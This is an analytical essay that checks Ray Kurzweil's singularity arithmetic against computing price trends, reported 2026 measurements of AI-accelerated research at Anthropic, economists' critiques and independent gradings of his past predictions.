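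Kurzweil also changed what the curve counts. He explained in 2001 that his projections from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation a neural network performs, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary one. He estimated that a factor of 100 amounted to about six years of progress at the time, and less later in the century. For someone counting ordinary calculations, the curve therefore reaches the 2023 milestone nearly six years later and the 2049 one a little over four years later.

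### How much computation a brain needs

To turn cps into brains, Kurzweil collected estimates from researchers who had imitated small parts of the nervous system, and scaled each one up.

- The roboticist Hans Moravec studied the part of the retina that detects edges and motion. It makes about ten million detections a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion a second in all. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than this tissue, which gives roughly 10^14 for the whole brain.
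- Lloyd Watts, who built software that imitates human hearing, needed about 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the total again comes to about 10^14.
- A simulation at the University of Texas used about 10^8 cps for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. At the same rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15.

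Kurzweil chose 10^16 calculations per second (cps) as a cautious estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce what each brain region does. He thought copying a particular person might require simulating every connection in detail, which would take about 10^19 cps.

Kurzweil took the agreement between the three estimates as a sign that they were about right. But all three depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation, for its weight or number of neurons, as the parts that process sights, sounds and movements. He called the cerebral cortex, which handles planning and most conscious thought, the least well understood part. If the cortex works differently from the parts he used, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

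With 10^16 cps for a brain, the curve does produce the milestones in the appendix. One brain's worth of computing costs $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. Kurzweil used a round figure of ten billion brains for humanity, which makes 10^26 cps. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computing towards the end of 2048, though he gave the year as 2049.

### A billion times all human intelligence

None of these milestones is the singularity. Kurzweil set that for 2045 because the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The arithmetic is short:

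1. People will spend about $10^12, a trillion dollars, on computation in a year. That is 10^9 lots of $1,000.
2. By the mid-2040s, each $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, so a year's spending will buy 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps.
3. All human brains together perform about 10^26 cps, and 10^35 is a billion times as much.

The second step doesn't fit the curve, which gives about 10^24.4 cps per $1,000 for 2045. At that rate, a year's spending would buy about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, not a billion times. Either the date should be 2049 or the multiple should be about forty times lower. The phrase "mid-2040s" is vague enough to obscure the difference, and elsewhere in the same chapter Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains by 2050. Special-purpose chips could make up the shortfall, since he expected them to be a thousand times more cost-effective on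 repetitive work, but he did not mention them in his sentence about the mid-2040s.

The choice of a billion matters more than this slip. Kurzweil calculated that a year's output of computing would match all human brains by the early 2030s, but said this would not be the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, objects in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that he gave no clear reason why the mid-2040s would be disruptive enough but the early 2030s would not. A billion might serve as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic should already have happened.

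The table shows how far the date moves with the multiple, using Kurzweil's curve and a steady trillion dollars a year.

| Year's output compared with all human brains | cps per $1,000 needed | Year on the curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 10^17 | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10^20 | 2034 |
| A million times | 10^23 | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10^26 | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10^29 | 2055 |

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counted the computers people make in a year, when he needed the number in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

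A more serious problem is that the calculation doesn't measure what Kurzweil meant by the singularity. In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, he described it as the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He also expected people to merge with their machines, with the help of tiny robots in the bloodstream. Factories could produce 10^35 cps of hardware a year while nobody had a brain implant and most of the hardware was used for purposes that don't speed up technical progress, such as advertising.

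### How sensitive the date is

Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter. If matching a brain takes 10^19 calculations per second (cps) instead of 10^16, $1,000 would buy enough computing power in about 2031 instead of 2023. He estimated that a thousandfold error would delay the singularity by about eight years, a millionfold error by fifteen and a billionfold error by twenty-one.

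These delays are short because the curve's doubling time keeps shrinking. A thousandfold shortfall takes ten doublings to make up, which would take ten years if the doubling time stayed at one year. A billionfold shortfall would take thirty. Starting from the curve's value for 2005, a fixed doubling time of one year would also delay the point at which $1,000 buys 10^26 cps to about 2056, seven years later than under the double exponential.

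Kurzweil was right that a rough forecast of this kind doesn't need a precise estimate of the brain's computing power. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the predicted date by about a decade, which is a small error in a forecast made forty years ahead. For someone planning the next ten years, though, that error could cover the whole period.

### From a billion to millions

The gain Kurzweil promises has changed over the years. In 2005 he wrote of both a billionfold increase and an expansion "by a factor of trillions". In a Big Think interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he again gave a billionfold increase for 2045. But in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045", and the publisher's summary on the jacket gives the figure as a millionfold.

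The comparison has changed too. The 2005 calculation compared a year's output of computers with all human brains, whereas the 2024 figure refers to how much people will add to their own minds. This change alone can't explain the smaller number, because 10^35 cps shared among ten billion people would give each person 10^25, still a billion times the capacity of one brain. The newer figure is closer to the 24 million that the 2005 curve gives for 2045.

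Kurzweil now also describes a more modest trend, in which computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months and follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is ordinary exponential growth, without the upward bend that the 2005 forecast needed. At that pace, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would shift the forecast date by about thirteen years instead of eight.

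Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045 even though the gain has shrunk by a factor of a hundred or more and the curve has straightened. This suggests that the date doesn't depend much on the calculation. It is better understood as his judgement of when the change will be large enough to call a singularity.

### Hardware and the software of intelligence

So far the calculation has covered only hardware. In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that hardware was not enough. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI also needs the right software, which could be obtained in three ways: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the first was very unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience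 would have to speed up enormously.

Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, and each advance makes the remaining task look bigger. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) highlighted their name for this, the "complexity brake". Their argument directly challenges the appendix model, in which knowledge always makes more knowledge easier to get.

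In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book. Kurzweil had already accepted Allen's first premise in that essay, where he called hardware capacity necessary but not sufficient. In the book, he predicted the hardware for a $1,000 brain by around 2020 and the software about a decade later, which is roughly his 2029 date for human-level AI. Both men thought software was essential, but they disagreed about how fast it would come.

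Kurzweil argued that progress would be fast because the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. He told Kelly in 2006 that the human genome, which contains the whole design, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once its repetitions are compressed. In the cerebellum, which has more than half the brain's neurons, a few types of cell repeat one basic wiring pattern billions of times. The Texas simulation, built on such knowledge, had 10,000 simulated neurons that learned to connect a tone with a puff of air to the eye, much as people and animals do. Damage to the simulated network had effects similar to those of real damage in rabbits. Kurzweil added that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year.

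This is a good answer to the claim that the brain is too complicated ever to understand, but a weaker answer to Allen's point about time. A biologist can read every letter of the genome and still not know how a child learns to count. The genome also describes how to grow a brain, not what an adult has learned with it. The cerebellum is an easy case because it is so uniform. Sharper scans provide more data, but Kurzweil had no comparable measure of how fast scientists turn data into understanding. AI Impacts similarly criticizes him for arguing that software would develop fast without comparing its pace with that of hardware or giving a timescale in years.

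Some of Kurzweil's sympathisers thought that understanding the brain was unnecessary. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. This is Allen's second route, duplication. The extra computing would delay the $1,000 brain by only about eight years, going by Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 cps for a detailed simulation. But researchers would still have to find out which details of a neuron matter before leaving out the rest, which takes some of the understanding that Cannon hoped to avoid.

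The third route has since produced the systems that Kurzweil cites as progress. GPT-4 and Gemini, which he called encouraging steps towards general intelligence in 2024, learned mainly from huge amounts of text and were not copied from a scanned brain. He had foreseen something like this in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn to read and then work through the world's literature, though he called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software. Allen's complexity brake is a weak objection to systems that people can train without understanding the brain. Brain scans and the size of the genome are also no guide to how long this route will take.

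## What computing and AI trends have done since the prediction

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is easier to check than his software forecast because computer prices and speeds can be measured. His curve gives about 10^16 cps per $1,000 for 2023 and about 10^17 for 2026. The newest machine in the price chart of his 2024 book delivers about 1.3 × 10^14 cps per $1,000, roughly one-eightieth of the curve's 2023 value. The curve reached that level at the start of 2017, so by this measure computing was six years behind his forecast.

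At sixteen months per doubling, the pace Kurzweil now gives, computing per dollar grew about 12,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, while the predicted curve required about 220,000-fold growth. Most of this gap opened because the doubling time stopped shrinking. At the same pace, the shortfall would reach about 180-fold by 2026.

### What counts as a calculation

These comparisons depend on the number format, meaning how many bits a computer uses to store each number. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip. A weather model may need the extra digits, but neural networks mostly work well without them, and chipmakers have added special circuits for the shorter formats.

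Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, sold for roughly $30,000. The table shows the chip's computing speed per dollar, based on that price and Nvidia's stated top speeds, and when Kurzweil's curve reached the same value.

| Number format | H100 top speed (cps) | cps per $1,000 | Year on the curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32-bit, general circuits | 6.7 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2011 |
| 16-bit, AI circuits | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 2015 |
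| 8-bit, AI circuits | 2.0 × 10^15 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 2016 |

Moving from 32-bit to 8-bit calculations makes the same chip look thirty times better, which is equal to six and a half years of progress at one doubling every sixteen months. The gain is real for anyone running a neural network, but chipmakers can't repeat it many times, since a number needs at least one bit. A trend line that starts with 32-bit machines and ends with 8-bit ones therefore overstates how fast the underlying hardware improves. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks computing trends, compared AI chips in a single number format and found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years.

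Short number formats are the fairer comparison for Kurzweil because his curve already includes the less demanding calculations of neural networks from 2000 onwards. He therefore can't make the same adjustment again to close the gap.

The slower pace moves his milestones by very different amounts. Starting from 1.3 × 10^14 cps in 2023, these are the dates at which $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain and of all human brains:

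| Milestone | Doublings needed | On the 2005 curve | At 16 months each | At two years each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One brain (10^16 cps) | 6.3 | 2023 | 2031 | 2036 |
| All human brains (10^26 cps) | 39.5 | 2049 | 2076 | 2102 |

If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity is right, $1,000 could still buy equivalent hardware within about ten years. His 2045 singularity would be harder to reach, because the billionfold multiple depended on $1,000 buying 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s. If the world spent ten trillion dollars a year on computing instead of one trillion, it would reach that multiple only four or five years sooner at the sixteen-month doubling pace.

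### More money and better algorithms

AI has improved much faster than chip prices alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, but if the cost-effectiveness of chips doubles every sixteen months, it grows only 1.7-fold a year. Developers made up the difference by spending more and running their chips for longer. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9.

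Developers also learned to get more from each calculation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given standard halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. Halving every eight months has the same effect as multiplying the available computing by 2.8 each year. Combined with the growth in training computation, the effect is the same as multiplying it by thirteen each year, or by between 7 and 26 over the whole range of these estimates.

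One can defend the date by counting better algorithms as extra computing. If both trends continue, $1,000 would then buy the equivalent of 10^26 cps by about 2041. The date would be about 2048 with the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress and about 2036 with the fastest. All three dates are earlier than the 2049 on Kurzweil's original curve.

But this mixes two different quantities. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for a brain covers only hardware, while Ho and colleagues measured the reduction in computation needed to predict text equally well. Nobody knows how much of that saving would apply to designing a drug or running a company.

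The algorithmic trend would also have to last for another 26 halvings after 2023. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. After 26 halvings of that number, a single H100 could train an equally good model in a few minutes. Ten years of data on language models are weak evidence that the trend will last that long, though it may be possible. Spending will reach a limit sooner. A training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost over $600 billion in 2033 if costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

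Recent progress gives Kurzweil's supporters a different reason to expect rapid change, based more on investment and research than on cheap hardware, but it doesn't vindicate the calculation behind 2045. This reason is strongest for the next few years, while investors can still afford larger training runs. After that, much depends on whether AI can take over the research.

### AI in AI research

Much of the direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would predict, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before the company introduced coding agents. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate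 was that its Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output, and the company thought the true figure was a bit lower.

By October, employees answering informal polls put the gain at about twelvefold with the best internal model. Even if they were right, the gain for the company as a whole could be much smaller. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, a 100-day project would take 45 days for the unchanged part and under 5 for the rest, so the overall speed would only double. Infinitely fast AI would raise this to 2.2 times. Further gains would require giving AI some of the remaining 45 per cent.

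In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They also do not measure the rate of progress, because a company could hand the easiest quarter of its research to AI and gain little speed.

METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

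The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The article adds that Anthropic had trained three of the models since the summer but not released them.

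The unreleased models make it harder to attribute the faster progress to a single unusually good model. If a company's scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one such model adds an extra 10, progress looks twice as fast that year but returns to normal the next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with Mythos as the single jump. The unreleased models, however, continue the steeper trend.

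METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster and so could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, this means that without AI's help Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think such causes could explain why it had lasted.

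"Twice as fast" is best treated as a rough figure. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 with models from other companies included. The tests favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the cause of the acceleration, and METR was very unsure about the 80 per cent.

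Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI research that makes two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the gain and further acceleration seems likely. This is a higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but that the private version contained figures that implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

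On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. The earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration therefore no longer reflects Anthropic's position, but the new finding is partly a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't published enough of that forecast for others to check.

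A doubled pace is also much less than an intelligence explosion, which would require the pace to keep rising. If AI progress doubled in speed in 2026 and then stayed at that rate, AI would reach its expected 2045 level in about 2036. That would matter a great deal to anyone with a ten-year plan.

Several economists and technologists doubt that it will. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their case. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, and that each gain in ability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but found that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, a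 possibility that Kurzweil's equations left out.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view, according to the same summary. He notes how quickly AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous mathematical problems, and argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to improve as quickly there. His comparison works best for ideas that a computer can test quickly. Testing a proposal for training a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips, far more than it takes to check a written proof.

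METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration now looks wrong in Anthropic's case. His argument about diminishing returns has not been refuted, because one doubling in one year is too little data to show whether another will follow.

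### Curves that bend the other way

People questioned the shape of Kurzweil's curve long before these figures existed. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the common versions of Moore's law did not match the chip industry's actual record. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that disputes over particular doubling times did not alter the exponential growth of computing. He was right, and computing kept growing exponentially over the next twenty years. But his 2045 prediction depended on the stronger claim that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, and testing that claim requires exact doubling times. His own later figure of sixteen months is longer than the roughly one year he reported in 2001.

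The physicist Theodore Modis went further in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that growth in nature and society follows an S-shaped curve, which resembles an exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a limit. The usual equation for such a curve is

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/L)

Here x is the quantity that grows, r is its initial growth rate and L is the limit. While x is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exponential. When x reaches half of L, the growth rate has fallen to half of r.

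The early part of such a curve contains almost no information about its limit. Two quantities might both start at 1 and at first double every year, one with a limit of a thousand and the other with a limit of a million. After five years they would stand at 31 and 32, too close for an observer with slightly noisy data to tell apart. After fifteen they would stand at about 970 and 31,700.

This is a strong argument against extending any exponential for forty years, but it can't show that a particular limit is near, and Kurzweil expects new methods of computing to overcome each limit. Computing per dollar has kept growing since 2005, but it hasn't sped up as he expected. Part of the growth came from moving to shorter number formats. With the format held constant, computing per dollar doubles every two years, which is considerably slower than his recent figure.

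### The rest of the economy

A singularity in Kurzweil's sense should eventually show up in economic statistics. William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for early signs of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He reasoned that automation would let people produce more with less labour, so productivity should rise faster and faster as a singularity approached. According to a summary relayed in *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), he found that productivity growth had long been weak and that unemployment showed no systematic rise.

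Nordhaus's key question was how easily cheap computing can replace other things. Suppose design accounts for 10 per cent of the cost of a house, and labour, land and materials for the rest. If computers made design free, the house would cost 10 per cent less, and further improvements in computers would not reduce the cost any more. Growth could accelerate sharply only if computing also replaced the bricklayers and reduced the need for land and materials, for instance through robots that build more cheaply.

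His data ended before today's language models arrived, and official figures can take years to show the effects of a new technology, so the weak productivity record up to 2015 is poor evidence about what AI will do by 2036. But it does count against Kurzweil's idea of a smooth acceleration already under way throughout the twentieth century, because the price of computing fell by a factor of billions during that time without a matching rise in output growth.

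The Australian economist John Quiggin had made a similar observation when he reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005. He republished the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He recalls that the book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes. He argued that people who work with computers mistake the pace of their own field for the pace of technology in general. Kurzweil answered that advances in computing and nanotechnology would make the slow sectors irrelevant, because nobody will wait for a ship if a machine at home can assemble the goods from atoms. Quiggin objected that nanotechnology of that kind had produced a lot of hype and little progress.

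Part of Quiggin's review now looks too pessimistic. It described the physical limits on shrinking transistors and noted that the industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. By Kurzweil's measure, computing per dollar has grown roughly 12,000-fold since then. Chipmakers found other ways to improve their products, as Kurzweil had expected.

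Quiggin's economic argument has held up better. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he asks how much more computing people buy as its price falls, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant, ε, and the price is P, total spending is proportional to P^(1 − ε). The table shows how total spending changes when the price falls a thousandfold.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in total spending |
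|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | Falls by half |
| 1.0 | Stays the same |
| 1.1 | Doubles |
| 1.5 | Grows 32-fold |

Quiggin writes that for decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. People bought far more computing but spent about the same share of their income on it. If the elasticity were clearly above 1, falling prices would make computing an ever larger part of the economy, which is roughly what a singularity would require. If it were below 1, computing's share would shrink however powerful the machines became.

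Quiggin thinks that superintelligent agents, if they are developed, would increase demand so fast that AI would take over the economy. Alternatively, AI could transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, but leave many others much as they are, and companies would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. In late November 2026 he found the second outcome a little more plausible, but said nobody could tell for sure. The past elasticity of demand is a poor guide to which outcome will occur, because it describes demand for machines that people had to operate. An AI that could do a whole job unaided would compete for the money employers now spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on computers.

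## How Kurzweil's predictions have fared

Kurzweil's supporters also defend his dates by citing his past accuracy, which they usually put at 86 per cent. РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), an article from a Russian state news agency, still repeats that figure in an account of his forecasts for 2029 and 2045. If so many of his predictions came true and that record carried over to harder questions, people would have good reason to plan around both dates.

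### Where the 86 per cent comes from

The figure is Kurzweil's own. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, went through the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book he had published in 1999. He counted 147 of them and graded them himself:

| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
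| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The 86 per cent combines the top two grades. "Essentially correct" meant that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He defended this grade on the grounds that the book had made its predictions by decade, and that his critics thought such things were decades or centuries away, if they happened at all. In a film he was making at the time, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil argued that in that case his vision of the future would still have been essentially correct.

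That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks no machine will ever pass, but it is less useful to anyone who had to act by a certain date. In the same review, Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and a four-year delay can ruin an inventor.

Lateness accounts for only 8 of the 86 points, however. His score depends much more on what he accepted as a match. For example, he had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this "essentially correct" by imagining someone at a desk and counting the phone, camera, music player, headset and printer, noting that several of these contain more than one computer.

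The score also depends on how a grader divides a book into predictions. In an earlier self-assessment of the same book, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 102 (94 per cent) entirely or essentially correct. Other graders later divided the book into 172 statements. Kurzweil predicted in one passage that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. Counted separately, the two claims score 50 per cent, but a grader who treated them as one prediction would probably mark it wrong.

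### Four predictions in detail

Kurzweil's clearest success comes from an earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s. In it, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. The prediction is easy to grade because it named a single public event and a deadline.

His forecast about ageing was just as definite, and it failed. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) claimed that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". Over the next decade, life expectancy in the United States rose by about two years in total. In 2016 he predicted that the gain would reach a full year per year in 2029. In April 2026 he moved that date to 2032, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *2032년 이후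 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026). He also said that people now get back four months for each year that passes, so by his own figures the yearly gain has shrunk since 2002, although he had predicted it would grow.

Graders disagree about Kurzweil's prediction that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings" and other ornaments. Kurzweil marked it correct, citing examples such as music players clipped to blouses, health monitors woven into underwear and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. At least one critic marked it false. A computer in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket in the ordinary sense, and few people in 2009 wore a computer as a ring. Smartwatches have since become common, so at least part of the prediction came true after the deadline.

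Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would be capable of 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2009. The fastest computer at the end of that year ran at roughly a tenth of that speed. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", but Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, because IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine that would begin operating in 2012.

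Both descriptions are accurate. If computing speed doubles every year, a tenfold shortfall takes a little over three years to make up. A laboratory that had planned a simulation for 2009 would have found the machine far too slow, but a historian in 2050 would hardly notice the delay. So Kurzweil's critics and supporters can agree on all the facts about a prediction and still grade it differently.

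### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, organised the most thorough independent grading. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reported the results for the 2009 predictions. Nine volunteers, recruited mainly through the discussion forum LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit, graded the 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Each worked through the statements in a random order, and together they made 531 assessments.

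Armstrong's instructions were generous in some respects. He told volunteers to accept any prediction that came true in the United States by 2011, two years late, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. But he also told them not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt. They were to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

The volunteers judged 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. The two-year allowance covers most of what Kurzweil called "essentially correct", so lateness can't explain much of the gap between his 86 per cent and these scores. The volunteers mostly disagreed with him about what his words meant or what people were using.

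All of these graders knew who had made the predictions, and volunteers from LessWrong are not a random sample of the public. The 12-point difference between the two groups also shows how much the choice of graders matters. Even so, Kurzweil's own score is far outside the range of their scores. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes his predictions as surprisingly good but his own assessment of them as very inaccurate.

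Armstrong repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported that the volunteers judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide on 10 per cent. The share judged at least weakly true was therefore 24 per cent for forecasts twenty years ahead, compared with 42 per cent for those ten years ahead.

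The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, judging all of them false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One was that phone calls would "routinely" include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. For 2009, Kurzweil had predicted only that such displays would exist, which he could defend by pointing to military equipment. The technology hardly changed between the two dates, but the later prediction clearly failed because it required routine use.

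The programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure, and found only 7 per cent of them accurate. Luu graded alone and used a different list, so his score isn't directly comparable with Armstrong's. His criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful than the score. He found that Kurzweil tends to round figures up in favour of acceleration, for instance by describing a rise in world life expectancy of 0.3 years per year as almost half a year, and that he kept making forecasts in the same way after earlier ones had failed.

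Alex Knapp's review in *Forbes* also judged most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The New Atlantis, an American journal, picked a favourite from Knapp's review, the prediction that by 2009 computing would have brought continued economic expansion, with falling prices outside the computer industry. American consumer prices did dip slightly in 2009, but because of a deep recession and cheaper oil. A grader who looked only at prices could have marked the prediction half right, even though the economy shrank that year.

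| Grader | Predictions graded | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong, direct volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Armstrong, Youtopia volunteers | Nearly all the same 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% | Not given | Not given |

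Some readers of these results suggested that Kurzweil predicts the right events but expects them too soon. He might be about ten years early, or events might take twice as long as he expects. These two corrections differ widely for distant dates. If he is ten years early, his 2029 forecast for human-level AI should come true in 2039 and his 2045 singularity in 2055. If everything takes twice as long, human-level AI should arrive in 2059, because the thirty years from 1999 to 2029 become sixty, and the singularity in 2085, because the forty years from 2005 to 2045 become eighty.

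There is probably no single correction that fits all of Kurzweil's predictions, because he did better in some fields than in others. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and usable machine translation had arrived by about 2019, and few people would have predicted them in 1999 from the methods of the time. This counts in favour of his 2029 forecast, which is mainly about software.

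### What has to happen by 2029

Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date since 1999, but what he expects to happen by then has changed. The date is still ahead, so the prediction has not yet proved right or wrong.

Kurzweil's criterion was at first the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it by text can't reliably tell it from a person. He argued in 2002 that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without intelligence "at a fully human level".

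By 2024 Kurzweil had changed his description, telling the *Guardian* that human-level intelligence generally means matching the most skilled people in a particular field. He said AI would do this in most respects by 2029, though some top skills might take a few years longer. РИА Новости describes his AGI as a computer that can do any job or task a person can, only better and faster. 이 reports that at a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, Kurzweil conceded that the definition of AGI may be vague but said AGI would certainly arrive by 2029.

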